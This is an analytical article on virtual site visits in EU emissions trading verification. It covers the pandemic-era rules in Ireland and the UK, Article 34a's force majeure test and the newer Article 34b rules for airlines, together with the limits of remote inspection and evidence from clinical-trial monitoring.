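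This caused little trouble at first, because verifiers had already done most of the work on the 2019 reports, which were due by 31 March 2020. In *NAB experiences with Virtual Site Visits*, Hissnauer (2020) reported on behalf of European Cooperation for Accreditation, the association of national accreditation bodies, that verifiers had finished the 2019 reports "almost exclusively" without virtual visits. They used remote methods in only a few verifications in late February and March. Hissnauer didn't say how many, and the legal basis for them is unclear.

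Irish verifiers also completed their visits for 2019 as normal, according to *CA experience of Virtual Site Visits* (Prendergast, 2020), a presentation by Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In the EU's separate scheme for ships' emissions, however, a considerable part of the verification work fell in March and April 2020.

The 2020 reports were a harder problem because verifiers would normally visit between the summer of 2020 and March 2021, and nobody knew when restrictions would apply. Regulators, accreditation bodies and verifiers discussed this at an online training event in September 2020. *Main take-aways from the September AV Training Event* (Oudenes, 2020) lists the need for clarity about COVID-19 among the main conclusions, and reports that this need led to changes in the AVR and to updated guidance on virtual visits. Until the European Commission adopted those changes,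 national regulators had to improvise.

### Stopgaps in the UK and Ireland

The UK's offshore platforms were still in the EU ETS in 2020. On 8 April, their regulator, OPRED, confirmed that operators' legal obligations continued during the pandemic, but promised to be flexible. OPRED's *Regulating Offshore Oil and Gas Installations during the Coronavirus (Covid-19) Outbreak* (2020) then allowed an operator to apply for a site visit waiver if it explained the additional risk to staff or the difficulty of making the planned visit. The operator also had to attach a risk assessment in which its verifier confirmed that the risk of missing a misstatement or non-conformity was acceptable, and described what it would do instead of the visit, including any virtual visit.

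OPRED seems to have gone further than the AVR allowed. Its offer covered platforms due a visit in 2020 under the rule requiring one every three years, and Article 31 rules out a waiver in that case. OPRED cited no provision allowing an exception. The decision was probably sensible anyway, since the alternative was to fly outsiders to crowded platforms during a pandemic.

Ireland's EPA took a different approach in draft guidance sent to operators and verifiers in October 2020. It already had a policy that its inspectors should never jeopardise health and safety to complete an inspection, and it applied the same principle to verifiers. At the highest level of Irish restrictions, people could attend a workplace only to provide essential services that they couldn't deliver remotely. Travellers from many regions abroad also had to restrict their movements for 14 days, which would have made a short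 trip impractical for a foreign verifier.

Under the draft guidance, a verifier could choose a virtual visit if the restrictions at the time prevented a physical one and reasonable efforts couldn't overcome them. It had to base the decision on its risk analysis and reduce the verification risk to an acceptable level. The operator had to provide evidence of the restrictions and explain how the verifier would carry out all the normal tasks of a site visit remotely. The verifier's report had to give the dates and length of the virtual visit.

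The operator didn't need permission in advance. It sent this information to the EPA with the verified report, and the EPA could reject the report if the verifier hadn't met all the requirements. In that case, the operator had to arrange a new verification, with a site visit, once the restrictions ended. After accepting the new report, the EPA would update the emissions in the registry, the electronic system that records emissions and allowances. It would also tell the accreditation body about any relevant findings.

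This made verifications quick to arrange, but an operator that relied on a poor video inspection in January might have to pay for a second verification in the summer. By November 2020, Prendergast had reported one successful virtual visit, made in October for the final emissions report of a site that was closing. The verifier reached reasonable assurance, but one visit to a closing site is little evidence of how virtual visits would work at a refinery in full operation.

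### The force majeure test

The European Commission adopted a common rule on virtual site visits on 14 December 2020. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/2084* (2020) inserted Article 34a into the AVR, though most of the regulation deals with other subjects, particularly the new activity level reports. Article 34a applied from 1 January 2021, three months before the 2020 reports were due.

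A recital links the amendment to the fourth trading period, which began on the same day, but the 2020 reports belonged to the third. Even so, accreditation bodies don't seem to have concluded that the 2020 reports fell outside the new rule. Hissnauer expected these bodies to assess how verifiers carried out virtual visits for those reports. The amended AVR also covers emissions from 1 January 2019 onwards.

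Article 34a allows a virtual visit only when "serious, extraordinary and unforeseeable circumstances" prevent a physical one. The circumstances must be outside the operator's control and persist despite all reasonable efforts to overcome them. Lawyers call this force majeure. *European emissions trading*, a notice from Germany's emissions trading authority (DEHSt), lists pandemics, war, terrorism, and natural or man-made disasters as examples. The obstacle can be local, so a single plant could qualify if a flood cut off its only access road.

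The cost or inconvenience of travel isn't enough to justify a virtual visit. "Reasonable efforts" probably include moving the visit to another month or sending a different auditor. If the lead auditor is in quarantine in January but a colleague could go in February, the verifier would struggle to show that a physical visit was impossible.

The word "unforeseeable" is hard to apply to a long pandemic. By autumn 2021, anyone planning a site visit could foresee that restrictions might return in the winter. A strict reading of the word would have made it hard to approve virtual visits after the first year, but several countries still allowed them in 2022.

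### The decision and the application

As with a waiver, the verifier decides first. It must base its decision on its risk analysis, check that the conditions are met and inform the operator without undue delay.

The verifier must also take measures to reduce the verification risk to an acceptable level, because it needs the same reasonable assurance that it would need after a physical visit. For example, it might check more invoices or interview more people.

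The operator then applies to the competent authority for approval. The application must contain:

- evidence that the circumstances make a physical visit impossible;
- information on how the verifier will carry out the virtual visit;
- the outcome of the verifier's risk analysis;
- evidence of the measures that the verifier has taken to reduce the verification risk.

The authority could therefore accept that a lockdown prevents anyone from entering the plant and still refuse a virtual visit because it doubts that the verifier can inspect the meters properly by video. The operator might then have no lawful way to complete the verification before the restrictions end, and the authority could make a conservative estimate of its emissions instead.

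Article 34a sets no conditions on the size or simplicity of the plant. A large refinery can qualify if nobody can get in, although it would not normally qualify for a waiver. The article also doesn't exclude a verifier that is new to the installation. The accreditation bodies were more cautious, and Hissnauer's presentation ruled out virtual visits after a change of verifier and for an operator's first verification.

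Even the smallest installations need the authority's approval for a virtual visit. For a gas-fired plant that emits 20,000 tonnes a year, the verifier alone can decide to waive the site visit, although a virtual visit would be a more thorough check. The verifier of such a plant would presumably choose the waiver if the plant met the other conditions.

### Authorising many visits at once

Individual approval is slow in a national lockdown, when a country with 500 installations could receive hundreds of almost identical applications in the weeks before 31 March. Article 34a(4) therefore allows the competent authority to authorise virtual visits collectively if similar circumstances affect a large number of installations or aircraft operators and "legally imposed national health reasons" require immediate action.

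An operator covered by a collective authorisation doesn't have to wait for a decision, but it must still inform the authority that the verifier has chosen a virtual visit and provide everything that an individual application would contain. The authority reviews this information when it assesses the operator's report, and tells the accreditation body what it concluded.

The drawback is that the authority may discover a poorly justified virtual visit only after the verifier has finished. Under Ireland's draft guidance, the EPA could then reject the report and require a new verification. Article 34a doesn't specify what the authority should do, but the authority could probably make a conservative estimate of the emissions. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/919* (2022), which contains the questionnaire for member states' annual reports on the EU ETS, lists verification that didn't comply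 with the AVR as one reason for such an estimate.

Paragraph 4 covers only health emergencies. If an earthquake closed a hundred plants, every operator would have to apply separately, even though the authority would have just as much reason to act quickly.

The UK set up its own emissions trading system in 2021 and wrote its own Article 34a. This version, in *The Greenhouse Gas Emissions Trading Scheme Order 2020* (2020), applied until the end of 2022. It had essentially the same force majeure test and also required a physical visit afterwards. It did not provide for collective authorisation, so the regulator had to decide on each application even during a national lockdown.

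### The physical visit afterwards

After a virtual visit under Article 34a, the verifier must still visit the site in person "without undue delay". The virtual visit allows the operator to meet the reporting deadline, and the verifier can later check on site what it couldn't see on a screen. Ireland's draft guidance, as Prendergast described it, required a later site visit only if the EPA rejected the report.

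The article doesn't specify when the delay begins. The most natural reading is that it begins when the obstacle disappears, because the verifier can't visit before then. The article also gives no number of days, so it leaves open how long a firm may take if it has forty postponed visits and can't make them all in the week after a lockdown.

It is also unclear what should happen if the physical visit reveals an error in a report the verifier has already found satisfactory. Suppose the verifier of the food factory with the forgotten boiler makes a virtual visit in February 2021. Staff show it the two boilers in the monitoring plan, and it issues a satisfactory opinion. In July, it visits the plant in person and finds the third boiler. Article 34a doesn't require the verifier to withdraw its opinion or the operator to submit a new report. The authority could presumably correct the emissions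 figure, but only if somebody told it about the boiler.

If a verifier never made the physical visit after a virtual one, the authority might not notice. In its questionnaire, the European Commission asks countries how many virtual visits took place, what kind of force majeure prevented physical ones, and whether the virtual visits were approved individually or collectively. Countries must also confirm that verifiers met the conditions of Article 34a. But the Commission doesn't ask separately whether or when the physical visits followed, so the answers can't show how long verifiers took to make them.

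The follow-up visit also matters for the rule that a verifier must visit at least once every three reporting periods. Article 31 refers only to "a site visit", and neither that article nor Article 34a settles whether a virtual one counts. There doesn't seem to be a clear official answer. The literal wording could include virtual visits, and the European Commission's guide for operators stresses that a virtual visit is not a waiver. But the rule makes most sense if it is meant to ensure that someone from the verification firm has recently seen the plant in person, which a virtual visit doesn't achieve.

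Whether the virtual visit counts makes little difference if the physical visit follows promptly, but it could matter a great deal if the verifier postpones it. Suppose a verifier visited a plant in person for the 2018 report, waived the visit for 2019, made a virtual visit for 2020 and then didn't follow it with a physical one. If the virtual visit doesn't count, the verifier must go to the plant for the 2021 report. If it does, the verifier could waive the visits for 2021 and 2022, and might not return in person until the 2023 report.

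### The return to normal procedures

OPRED ended its pandemic arrangements fairly early. It told operators in a letter of 5 August 2021, *United Kingdom Emissions Trading Scheme (UK ETS) offshore site visits by verifiers*, that the pre-pandemic obligations applied again. Every offshore installation needed a site visit for either 2021 or 2022. The letter made no allowance for virtual visits in 2020, which suggests that OPRED didn't want those visits to delay the next physical one.

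OPRED spread the visits over two years because of the earlier restrictions and verifiers' limited capacity. An operator that chose 2022 had to submit a waiver request for 2021, with its verifier's risk assessment, by late October. New installations didn't have this choice and needed a visit in their first calendar year of operation. Operators giving up their permits also needed a visit.

Some platforms could have gone four reporting years in a row without a visit, when the normal maximum is two. If a verifier had last visited a platform for 2017, the next visit was due for 2020. With pandemic waivers for 2020 and 2021, the verifier didn't have to return until 2022.

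Germany kept its simplified procedure for much longer. DEHSt announced that the conditions for collective authorisation no longer applied because the pandemic had eased, and that virtual visits would need individual approval from the fourth quarter of 2023. By then, Article 34a had applied for almost three years. The paragraph on collective authorisation requires legally imposed health reasons. It is doubtful that Germany still had any that late, so DEHSt may have kept the procedure somewhat longer than the text strictly allowed.

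Virtual visits are still possible in Germany after the notice, but DEHSt has returned to the ordinary procedure under Article 34a. The verifier still decides whether force majeure prevents a physical visit. It then fills in DEHSt's application form, and the operator submits the form electronically.

The European Commission didn't repeal Article 34a after the pandemic either. The 2024 amendment lengthened the article's heading, but the text in Better Regulation's *Virtual site visits for the verification of operator's or aircraft operator's report* (2024), which has applied since 16 May 2024, contains the same force majeure test and the same duty to make a physical visit without undue delay.

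### How many virtual visits there were

In its carbon market report for 2021, reproduced by EU Monitor, the European Commission counted 18 countries that allowed virtual visits because of the pandemic. Authorities approved them for 460 of the 8,757 installations in the system (about 5%) and 64 of the 371 aircraft operators (about 17%). In 2022, only six countries allowed them, for 31 installations and 25 aircraft operators. The number for 2023 is unclear.

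Virtual visits were probably more common among aircraft operators because the "site" of an airline is usually an office, where a physical visit adds less. Some airlines are also based outside Europe, so travel restrictions may have affected their verifiers for longer. This would help explain why the number of virtual visits fell by 93% for installations between 2021 and 2022, but only by 61% for aircraft operators.

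The figures for 2021 may be too low. The Commission reported the visits that authorities "approved", and visits under a collective authorisation don't need individual approval. Its questionnaire covers both kinds of visit, but the published total doesn't separate them. If some countries left out collectively authorised visits, the real number could be much higher, especially if Germany did, since it has the most installations in the system.

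The period the figures cover is also uncertain. The Commission gave them for the "2021 compliance cycle", which probably means the reports on 2021 emissions. Verifiers would have checked most of those in the winter of 2021 to 2022. The count may therefore exclude many virtual visits that verifiers made in early 2021, when restrictions were stricter, to check reports on 2020 emissions.

Regulators' own inspections also declined. The Commission noted that authorities couldn't visit installations or aircraft operators for much of the first half of 2021. Sixteen countries still reported on-site inspections of installations that year, but none reported any for aviation, compared with 13 in 2020. Because the restrictions also kept inspectors out, inspections could do little to make up for verifiers' missing site visits.

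## How a virtual visit is carried out and what it can miss

The verifier and the operator have to agree on much more in advance for a virtual visit than for a physical one, because the operator's staff carry the camera, open the doors and find the files. A verifier who walks through a plant can open a door or question a technician as soon as something looks odd.

Article 34a doesn't prescribe the steps of a virtual visit, but Prendergast's account of practice at Ireland's EPA and advice from other inspection fields suggest a typical order. The most detailed advice is in European Cooperation for Accreditation's *Guidance on remote assessments* (2022). The association wrote it for accreditation bodies but says it may also suit other kinds of assessment.

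### Preparing the visit

The operator first sends a detailed site plan, because a verifier who sees the site only through a camera can easily lose track of how the rooms are laid out. The European Medicines Agency's *Guidance related to GMP/GDP and PMF distant assessments* (2024), for inspectors of medicine manufacturers and distributors, suggests keeping the site's drawings at hand for this reason.

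The verifier also needs more documents in advance than for a physical visit, because nobody can hand over a paper file on request. The verification firm LRQA requires an "evidence pack" for remote work, according to its client note *EU ETS Phase 4 Annual, Emissions Verification Process*, and tells the client at the contract stage what the pack must contain.

The next step is to test the connection. European Cooperation for Accreditation suggests a trial session in which everyone practises using the sound and screen sharing. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates, recommends checking the network type, expected bandwidth and hardware (Eglovitch, 2024, *PIC/S offers guidance on remote inspections*). At a factory, it makes sense to run the test beside the meters as well as in the office, because thick walls and steel equipment can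 block a signal. Some buildings may need a mobile connection instead of Wi-Fi.

The two sides then agree on which areas to show. The Irish EPA's list covered emission sources, meters, the main processes and the boundary. The list lets the operator arrange access and safety measures and make sure the right people are available for interviews.

### The visit itself

During a virtual visit, an employee films the equipment while the verifier watches and asks questions. *Embrace Technology to Get the Most Out of Remote Audits* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2021) reports that in noisy areas, a second employee with a headset may need to describe what the first is filming. The European Medicines Agency also mentions drones and smart glasses, which have a built-in camera and leave the wearer's hands free.

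Video can work well for checking a single meter. At the plant where staff recorded the unconverted gas volume, the verifier could ask an employee to show the meter's serial number, both displays and the day's logbook entry. It would then see that staff had copied the wrong display, and could find the 4,800 missing tonnes without travelling. The verifier would need to know that the meter has two displays, but this should be in the manual or the monitoring plan.

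For the data checks, the operator can share its screen or give the verifier read-only access to its computer systems. Read-only access provides better evidence because the verifier can open any file, whereas an employee sharing a screen chooses what to open and can close a spreadsheet before the verifier notices a second tab. European Cooperation for Accreditation advises assessors to use more than one screen so that they can read a document while talking to staff.

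Interviews are the easiest part to move online, but the verifier sees less body language and can't tell who else is in the room. In *Conduct of remote inspections*, a regulatory inspector described remote inspections as similar to on-site ones, "minus the *ad hoc* face-to-face interactions". Those interactions may matter more in a factory than in an office, because a technician who would mention a problem during a walk through the plant is less likely to join a video call to report it.

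A virtual visit doesn't necessarily take less of the verifier's time. European Cooperation for Accreditation recommends more frequent breaks and allows flexible hours, provided the assessors don't shorten the total assessment time. The European Medicines Agency warns that a distant assessment may take longer than the equivalent on-site inspection.

After the visit, the verifier may ask for missing documents, hold another interview or repeat any part disrupted by a poor connection. It then records the dates and duration of the visit. European Cooperation for Accreditation also wants assessors to report any limitations, which is at least as useful to a regulator as the duration, because a two-hour video visit may never have shown the boiler house. The European Commission, in a recital to the 2024 amendment of the AVR, also saw a need to clarify when the last physical visit took place.

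### Two Irish experiences

The verifier of the closing Irish site reached an opinion of reasonable assurance after a virtual visit in October 2020. Nobody reported a second check, so this case doesn't show whether the opinion was correct.

A closing site is also an unusual test of a virtual visit. Fewer processes may be running, which makes the verifier's work easier. But if the operator dismantles the plant soon afterwards, nobody can return to look for a boiler that the camera missed.

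The EPA used its own video visits for a different purpose, which was to see greenfield sites (new developments) before it issued permits, while it was considering their permit applications and monitoring plans. Its staff had studied the site plans and tested their equipment, and the sites had Wi-Fi for live video. They could arrange further interviews, and a physical visit later if needed.

The EPA had to judge whether the proposed monitoring suited the plant, not whether twelve months of reported emissions were correct. A verifier would normally visit the plant before the operator submitted its first emissions report, and could catch anything the EPA had overlooked. When a verifier makes a virtual visit just before the reporting deadline, there is no similar check on what they miss until the later physical visit.

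Prendergast concluded that virtual visits could work well but did not replace physical ones. She also called for a contingency plan in case the authority found problems with a virtual visit when it reviewed the report.

### What the accreditation bodies expected

Hissnauer presented the accreditation bodies' position in the same month as Prendergast. The bodies wanted each verification firm to train its staff and have a written procedure for virtual visits, covering its video tools, remote access and data security. For each visit, the firm had to approve a specific risk analysis and justification, put the schedule, contacts and random samples in its audit plan, and tell its accreditation body.

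Much of this helps a virtual visit run properly but doesn't make the verifier more likely to find an error. The same is true of some later advice. In guidance on aviation from February 2026, the European Commission asks verifiers to consider the risk that they will miss a misstatement because they aren't on site. Its examples of ways to reduce that risk are formal procedures, additional planning, expertise in the IT tools and information security. These are sensible, but none would reveal a boiler left out of the video.

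Hissnauer lists several limitations of virtual visits. Some operators keep the primary evidence, such as delivery slips or logbooks, only on paper at the site. Staff can scan the documents the verifier requests, but the verifier can't look through the rest of the folder. The right people may also be unavailable, the connection may be poor, or the measuring equipment may be inaccessible.

Complex installations are even harder to check remotely. Steam from one boiler might serve two production lines and a neighbouring factory, and the operator's free allowances can depend on how much goes to each. In guidance on free-allocation data, the European Commission (2024) expects verifiers to understand sub-installation boundaries, waste gases and heat from combined heat and power plants. A verifier can follow these flows on a diagram, but would struggle to check the diagram against the actual pipes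 through a phone camera that shows one stretch at a time.

Control rooms pose a similar problem because their systems contain so much data. On site, a verifier can sit beside the person at the controls and trace a signal from the meter to the stored value. Hissnauer recommended checking the data links from control rooms and the boundaries of complex installations during the on-site part of the work.

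Safety or data protection rules may also ban phones and cameras from parts of a plant. An ordinary phone could ignite explosive gas in the air, so the verifier may be unable to see some of the fuel equipment at a refinery. European Cooperation for Accreditation adds that some checks depend on hearing, smell, touch or an unrestricted view.

It makes sense that the accreditation bodies exclude verifiers new to the operator from virtual visits, because those verifiers have only the operator's plan to compare with the video, and no memory of the site. Other fields have made exceptions. *Hybrid Mentorship of Medical Laboratories to Achieve ISO 15189:2012 Accreditation in Malawi* describes laboratories that had their initial assessments in October 2020 and in June and July 2022. Their accreditation body worked by Zoom and instant messaging during the travel restrictions and returned to on-site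 assessments only in September 2022. So remote first assessments are possible, although the paper doesn't show how much the assessors missed.

Hissnauer also listed advantages of virtual visits. The operator has to do more to demonstrate that its system follows the monitoring plan. An agreed schedule should keep everyone attentive, and the verifier saves time on safety preparations and travel between sites. The time savings are easy to believe, but the claim about attention is more doubtful because European Cooperation for Accreditation later advised extra breaks. An operator can also demonstrate everything in its monitoring plan very well without knowing that the plan is incomplete.

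The presentation concluded that virtual visits were "expected to be effective and equivalent" to physical ones for simple installations and experienced verifiers. This forecast came after very little use of virtual visits in the EU ETS, though the accreditation bodies could also draw on experience from other schemes.

When travel is possible, the European Medicines Agency's later guidance similarly allows distant assessments of sites with limited activities and a good compliance history, such as importers that handle only paperwork. It advises against using distant assessments for consecutive inspections.

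### When the operator controls the camera

The main weakness of a virtual visit is that the operator chooses what the camera shows. This helps a dishonest operator, but an honest one can also leave out equipment by mistake. At the food factory with the forgotten boiler, the employee who looks after the monitoring plan could answer every question truthfully and still film only the two boilers she knows about.

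A verifier can regain some control by directing the route live. In *Virtual site visit for EDF wind project in North America*, the engineering and certification firm DNV describes how its experts guided the client's staff around the site in real time. This is DNV's own account, but live direction is clearly better than a film the operator made earlier and could have edited.

How useful a video tour is depends on where the verifier asks the employee to take the camera. If the employee follows the pipes from the listed gas meter, the video will show only the two known boilers. The third boiler has a separate gas connection, so the verifier would do better to ask for a walk around the outside of every building, with the camera on the chimneys and gas inlets. Even then, the camera has a narrower view than a person on site, and the verifier may not notice a doorway that the employee passes.

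Outside evidence can help plan the route. PIC/S suggests comparing a site's layout with online satellite maps and using GPS coordinates to confirm the location. A satellite image could reveal a building that isn't on the operator's plan, or a chimney with no corresponding boiler. It won't show a new boiler inside an old building, and it may predate recent changes to the site.

Unannounced requests make it harder for an operator to prepare a misleading tour. Suppose a plant has 60 meters and six of them don't match the serial numbers in the file. If the verifier sends the operator a list of five meters a week before the visit, the operator can make sure those five look right. If the verifier instead picks five at random during the call, there is about a 42% chance of finding at least one mismatch, which would justify a larger sample.

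This conflicts with the need to arrange access and safety in advance. A reasonable compromise is for the verifier to agree on the areas beforehand but choose the individual meters, files and doors during the call. The operator may still refuse a request, for example by saying that the phone has no signal behind a certain door, and the verifier can't easily tell whether that is true. The verifier should record the refusal and treat the area as unchecked. If several requests fail in ways that suit the operator, the verification should probably wait for a physical visit.

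Inspectors can also avoid remote methods when they have reason to distrust a firm. European Cooperation for Accreditation says these methods may be unsuitable for firms with a poor record of transparency and cooperation. According to Eglovitch, the warning signs listed by PIC/S include whistleblower complaints, recalls and a gap of more than four years since the last inspection. During a lockdown, however, a verifier with an untrustworthy client may have to choose between a video inspection and no inspection.

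The physical visit that must follow under Article 34a is the strongest remedy, because it can reveal permanent equipment that the virtual visit missed. An operator that knows someone will come also has less reason to hide such equipment. But temporary equipment may be gone by then, and the operator may already have surrendered too few allowances.

Elsewhere, inspectors plan the remote and physical parts together. *A centralized hybrid model for regulatory inspection readiness* describes inspections of radiotherapy centres in which the inspector began reviewing records about 14 days before the site visit. The inspector estimated that the review took one to two hours per site. The centres corrected missing or unclear records before the visit, so the inspector could then concentrate on physical checks.

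The 2021 version of Gold Standard's *Site Visit and Remote Audit Requirements and Procedures* required carbon-credit auditors to visit a project in person within two years of its start and every three years afterwards, and allowed remote audits in between under certain conditions. Gold Standard widened the scope for remote audits in 2023.

### Measured comparisons

Few of these recommendations rest on a measured comparison of remote and on-site audits. GUTcert's *Remote Audits* (2025), a certification firm's instruction that also covers the standard for emissions verifiers, sets comparable results as an aim. Testing whether remote auditors achieve this would require counting what they find and what they miss.

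*Minimizing the Impact of the COVID-19 Epidemic on Oncology Clinical Trials* compares on-site and remote checks in a fairly similar setting. Drug companies send monitors to hospitals to check reported trial data against patients' records, much as a verifier checks an emissions report against meter readings. In the same trials at Beijing Cancer Hospital, monitors checked 1,120 participants on site from February to July 2019 and 1,318 remotely in the same months of 2020. The table shows their findings per 100 participants.

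| Type of error or omission | On site, 2019 | Remote, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Forms used to report trial data | 72 | 72 |
| Original records | 78 | 12 |
| Informed consent | 11 | 2 |
| Adverse events | 57 | 39 |
| Visits that broke the trial protocol | 52 | 64 |
| Doses that broke the trial protocol | 25 | 54 |
| All findings | 355 | 290 |

Remote monitors found as many problems in the reporting forms as on-site monitors, but 85% fewer in the original records. This fits the accreditation bodies' concern about paper evidence, and the study recommends better extraction of data from paper records. If the same applied to emissions reports, a remote verifier would be good at checking a spreadsheet but much worse at checking the logbook its figures came from.

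The study can't establish how many errors the remote monitors missed, because nobody checked the same records both remotely and on site. The pandemic itself disrupted appointments and treatment, which probably explains much of the rise in protocol violations. Consent problems may have fallen partly because the trials were a year older and fewer new participants were signing forms. The study was also retrospective, and the paper lists selection and information bias as risks. I still take the gap in original records seriously, because it is very large and has an obvious explanation.

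Counts of findings can differ widely between regulators even without remote work. *Descriptive Analysis of Good Clinical Practice Inspection Findings* compared 49 inspections that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency had in common from 2009 through 2015. At the 26 inspections of clinical investigators, who run trials locally, the FDA recorded 170 findings and the European agency 320. At the other 23, of trial sponsors and contract research organisations, the FDA recorded 165 and the European agency 300.

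Both agencies presumably inspected in person, well before the pandemic. The European agency may have looked harder, or it may have recorded one problem as several findings. A study that compared one agency's remote inspections with another's physical ones could therefore find a twofold difference that had nothing to do with inspecting remotely. Judgement also varies within an agency. In *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes*, which covers 2017 to 2023, the final classification was an upgrade on the recommended one for 60 inspections and a downgrade for 39.

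The number of findings may also be a poor guide to their importance. *Meta‐audit of laboratory ISO accreditation inspections* attributed 38% of recorded non-compliances to failings by the laboratory and 57% solely to the requirements of the standard. Almost twice as many non-compliances concerned missing equipment labels as defective equipment. A remote auditor who overlooked every missing label would score badly on a count of findings but miss little that affected the results. For emissions reports, it would be better to measure findings in tonnes than to count them.

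Evidence from management-system certification is weaker. Quality Magazine reported a certification company's survey in which 83% of respondents said a remote audit gave the same or better value for money, and 87% found it easy to arrange. The survey measured customer satisfaction, and a client might be satisfied with an auditor who overlooked its mistakes.

No published study appears to compare the errors that verifiers find in virtual and physical visits under the EU ETS. The follow-up visits required by Article 34a could have provided data for this comparison, since the same firm should have seen each plant first by video and then in person. If verifiers had found an important omission at 5% of the 460 installations with approved virtual visits in the 2021 cycle, there would have been 23 cases to study. Verifiers would have had some reason to play down their own earlier mistakes, so accreditation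 bodies would ideally have observed a sample of the follow-up visits.

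## Remote visits now allowed without an emergency

Nobody had published such a comparison when virtual visits became available outside emergencies. In May 2024, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1321* added Article 34b to the AVR to allow virtual visits to aircraft operators even when the verifier could easily travel. Separate EU rules for ships and for imported goods also allow virtual visits without an emergency. Factories and power stations in the EU ETS can still have virtual visits only in cases of force majeure, under Article 34a.

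### Airlines

Under Article 34b, the verifier alone decides whether to make a virtual visit. It must base the decision on its risk analysis, establish that it can access all relevant data remotely, and take measures to keep the verification risk acceptably low. It then tells the airline its decision without undue delay. The airline doesn't have to apply to the competent authority, and the verifier doesn't have to follow the virtual visit with a physical one, which it would have to do after an emergency.

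Instead, the article lists situations in which the verifier must go in person:

- The verifier is checking the operator's emissions report for the first time.
- The verifier has not made a physical visit in either of the two preceding reporting periods.
- The operator made significant changes to its monitoring plan during the reporting period.
- The operator's compliance status for the previous reporting period was anything other than "A" in the EU's emissions registry.

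If a verifier visits an airline in person for the 2025 report, it can make virtual visits for 2026 and 2027 but must visit in person again for 2028. The interval is the same as for waivers at installations, but Article 34b, unlike Article 31, specifies a physical visit, so an airline can't rely on virtual visits indefinitely.

The compliance status is a rough indicator of risk. Broadly, an "A" means that the operator surrendered enough allowances on time to cover its verified emissions. An airline with perfect data would therefore get a physical visit if it surrendered its allowances three weeks late, while an airline that had to correct a dozen misstatements during verification would keep its "A" if it surrendered on time. The verifier should consider those misstatements in its risk analysis, but Article 34b doesn't require a physical visit because of them.

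The compliance condition doesn't apply to operators whose reported data come from a simplified tool without their input. Late payment is weak evidence about data that the operator couldn't change. Verifiers can already waive visits to operators that use these tools, so Article 34b matters mainly for larger airlines.

Article 34a remains available to airlines in an emergency. If a war closes the airspace in a year when the verifier should visit in person, the verifier can visit virtually instead.

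### What the verification report must disclose

Since the authority doesn't approve virtual visits to airlines in advance, it may first learn of one from the verification report. The 2024 amendment therefore expanded Article 27's list of what the report must contain. The verifier must give the reasons for a virtual visit and, if the authority had to approve it, the date of approval. After a virtual visit under Article 34a or 34b, the verifier must also give the date of the last physical visit. The European Commission explains in a recital that this information lets authorities and accreditation bodies monitor compliance with the rules on virtual visits.

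If a verifier makes a virtual visit for an airline's 2028 report and gives 10 October 2025 as the date of the last physical visit, the authority can see that the verifier should have gone in person. A date in February 2026 would be harder to interpret, because the visit might have been for either the 2025 or the 2026 report. The authority would have to check the earlier verification reports to find out which.

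The date is less useful for checking whether the verifier made the physical visit required after an emergency. If the verifier makes a virtual visit in February and issues its report in March, the last physical visit listed in that report will predate the emergency. The follow-up visit cannot appear until the next year's report.

Article 27 doesn't require the date of the last physical visit when the verifier waives the visit altogether. For a low-emission installation, whose waiver needs no approval, an authority checking the three-year rule must consult the reports for earlier years. Article 27 could easily have required the date for waived visits too.

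As a further check, the Commission expects accreditation bodies to examine, during their annual surveillance, whether verifiers meet the conditions for virtual visits to airlines and how well they conduct those visits.

### Ships

Shipping joined the EU ETS in 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2917* (2023) sets out the verification rules, partly to bring site visits closer to the practice in other sectors. As with airlines, the "site" is usually an office.

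Under Article 18, reproduced in the online law collection Lexaris, the verifier chooses where to go based on its risk analysis and the location of most of the data. After a visit on shore, it may also board the ship if it concludes that it needs to see it. DNV counts a visit to the ship management company's main office toward the entire fleet, but a visit to a ship only toward that ship, according to its *Site visit requirements under EU MRV and FuelEU Maritime*. DNV says basic checks typically take at least a day, so a day or two in an office could cover dozens of ships.

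The verifier may replace the physical visit with a virtual one if its risk analysis supports this and it meets any one of these conditions:

- It sufficiently understands the ship's monitoring and reporting systems.
- Those systems are simple enough not to require a physical visit.
- It can obtain and assess all the necessary information remotely.
- Force majeure prevents a physical visit.

These conditions are fairly easy to meet, since most verifiers that have checked a ship before could claim to understand its systems. To waive the visit altogether, the verifier must meet all of the first three conditions. The earlier shipping rules let a verifier waive a visit if it met just one of them.

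Outside an emergency, the verifier may make a virtual visit only if there has been a physical one in the three preceding reporting periods. DNV takes this to mean at least one physical visit every four years, starting in 2024. But the regulation counts only periods that start "after 1 January 2024". The 2024 period started on that day, so read literally, the count begins with 2025.

The wording also leaves a larger gap. The three-period limit applies to virtual visits, while a separate rule bars the verifier from waiving a visit if it made none in the two preceding periods. A virtual visit seems to count as a visit under that second rule. A verifier could therefore go in person in year 1, waive the visits in years 2 and 3, make a virtual visit in year 4, waive two more, and return in person only in year 7. DNV doesn't read the rules this way, and allows at most two waivers in each four-year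 period. The authority could also object to the waivers, because the company must inform it of each one and it then has two months to respond. The company doesn't have to inform the authority of a virtual visit in advance.

A verifier that is new to a ship must visit it, but the visit can be virtual. One option in DNV's schedule is a virtual visit in the first year, waived visits in the next two, and a physical visit in the fourth. Article 34b rules this out for airlines.

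In practice, shipping companies may have little use for virtual visits. DNV recommends a physical visit every three years with waivers in between, which avoids virtual visits. A virtual visit would only postpone the next physical one by a year, and DNV charges its standard hourly rates for both.

Before a ship's first report, the verifier also assesses its monitoring plan, including whether the plan lists all the engines and other emission sources on board. It can do this remotely under similar conditions, with no maximum period between physical visits. This is less risky than it would be at the food factory with the forgotten boiler, because a ship's engines normally burn fuel that suppliers deliver to its tanks, and each delivery is documented. The verifier must compare the reported consumption with these purchases. If the plan omits a small engine, the fuel for that engine should still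 appear in the total.

The company also submits a report that adds up the emissions of all its ships. The verifier can check this report virtually whenever it can get all the information remotely, again with no maximum period between physical visits. A visit adds little here because the verifier mostly has to confirm that no ship is missing and that the sums are right.

### Fuel suppliers

The EU has also created a second emissions trading system, which covers fuels for buildings, road transport and some smaller industries. Checking every driver and household would be impractical, so fuel suppliers report the emissions. Monitoring began on 1 January 2025, and the 2024 amendment sets a deadline of 30 April 2026 for the first verified reports.

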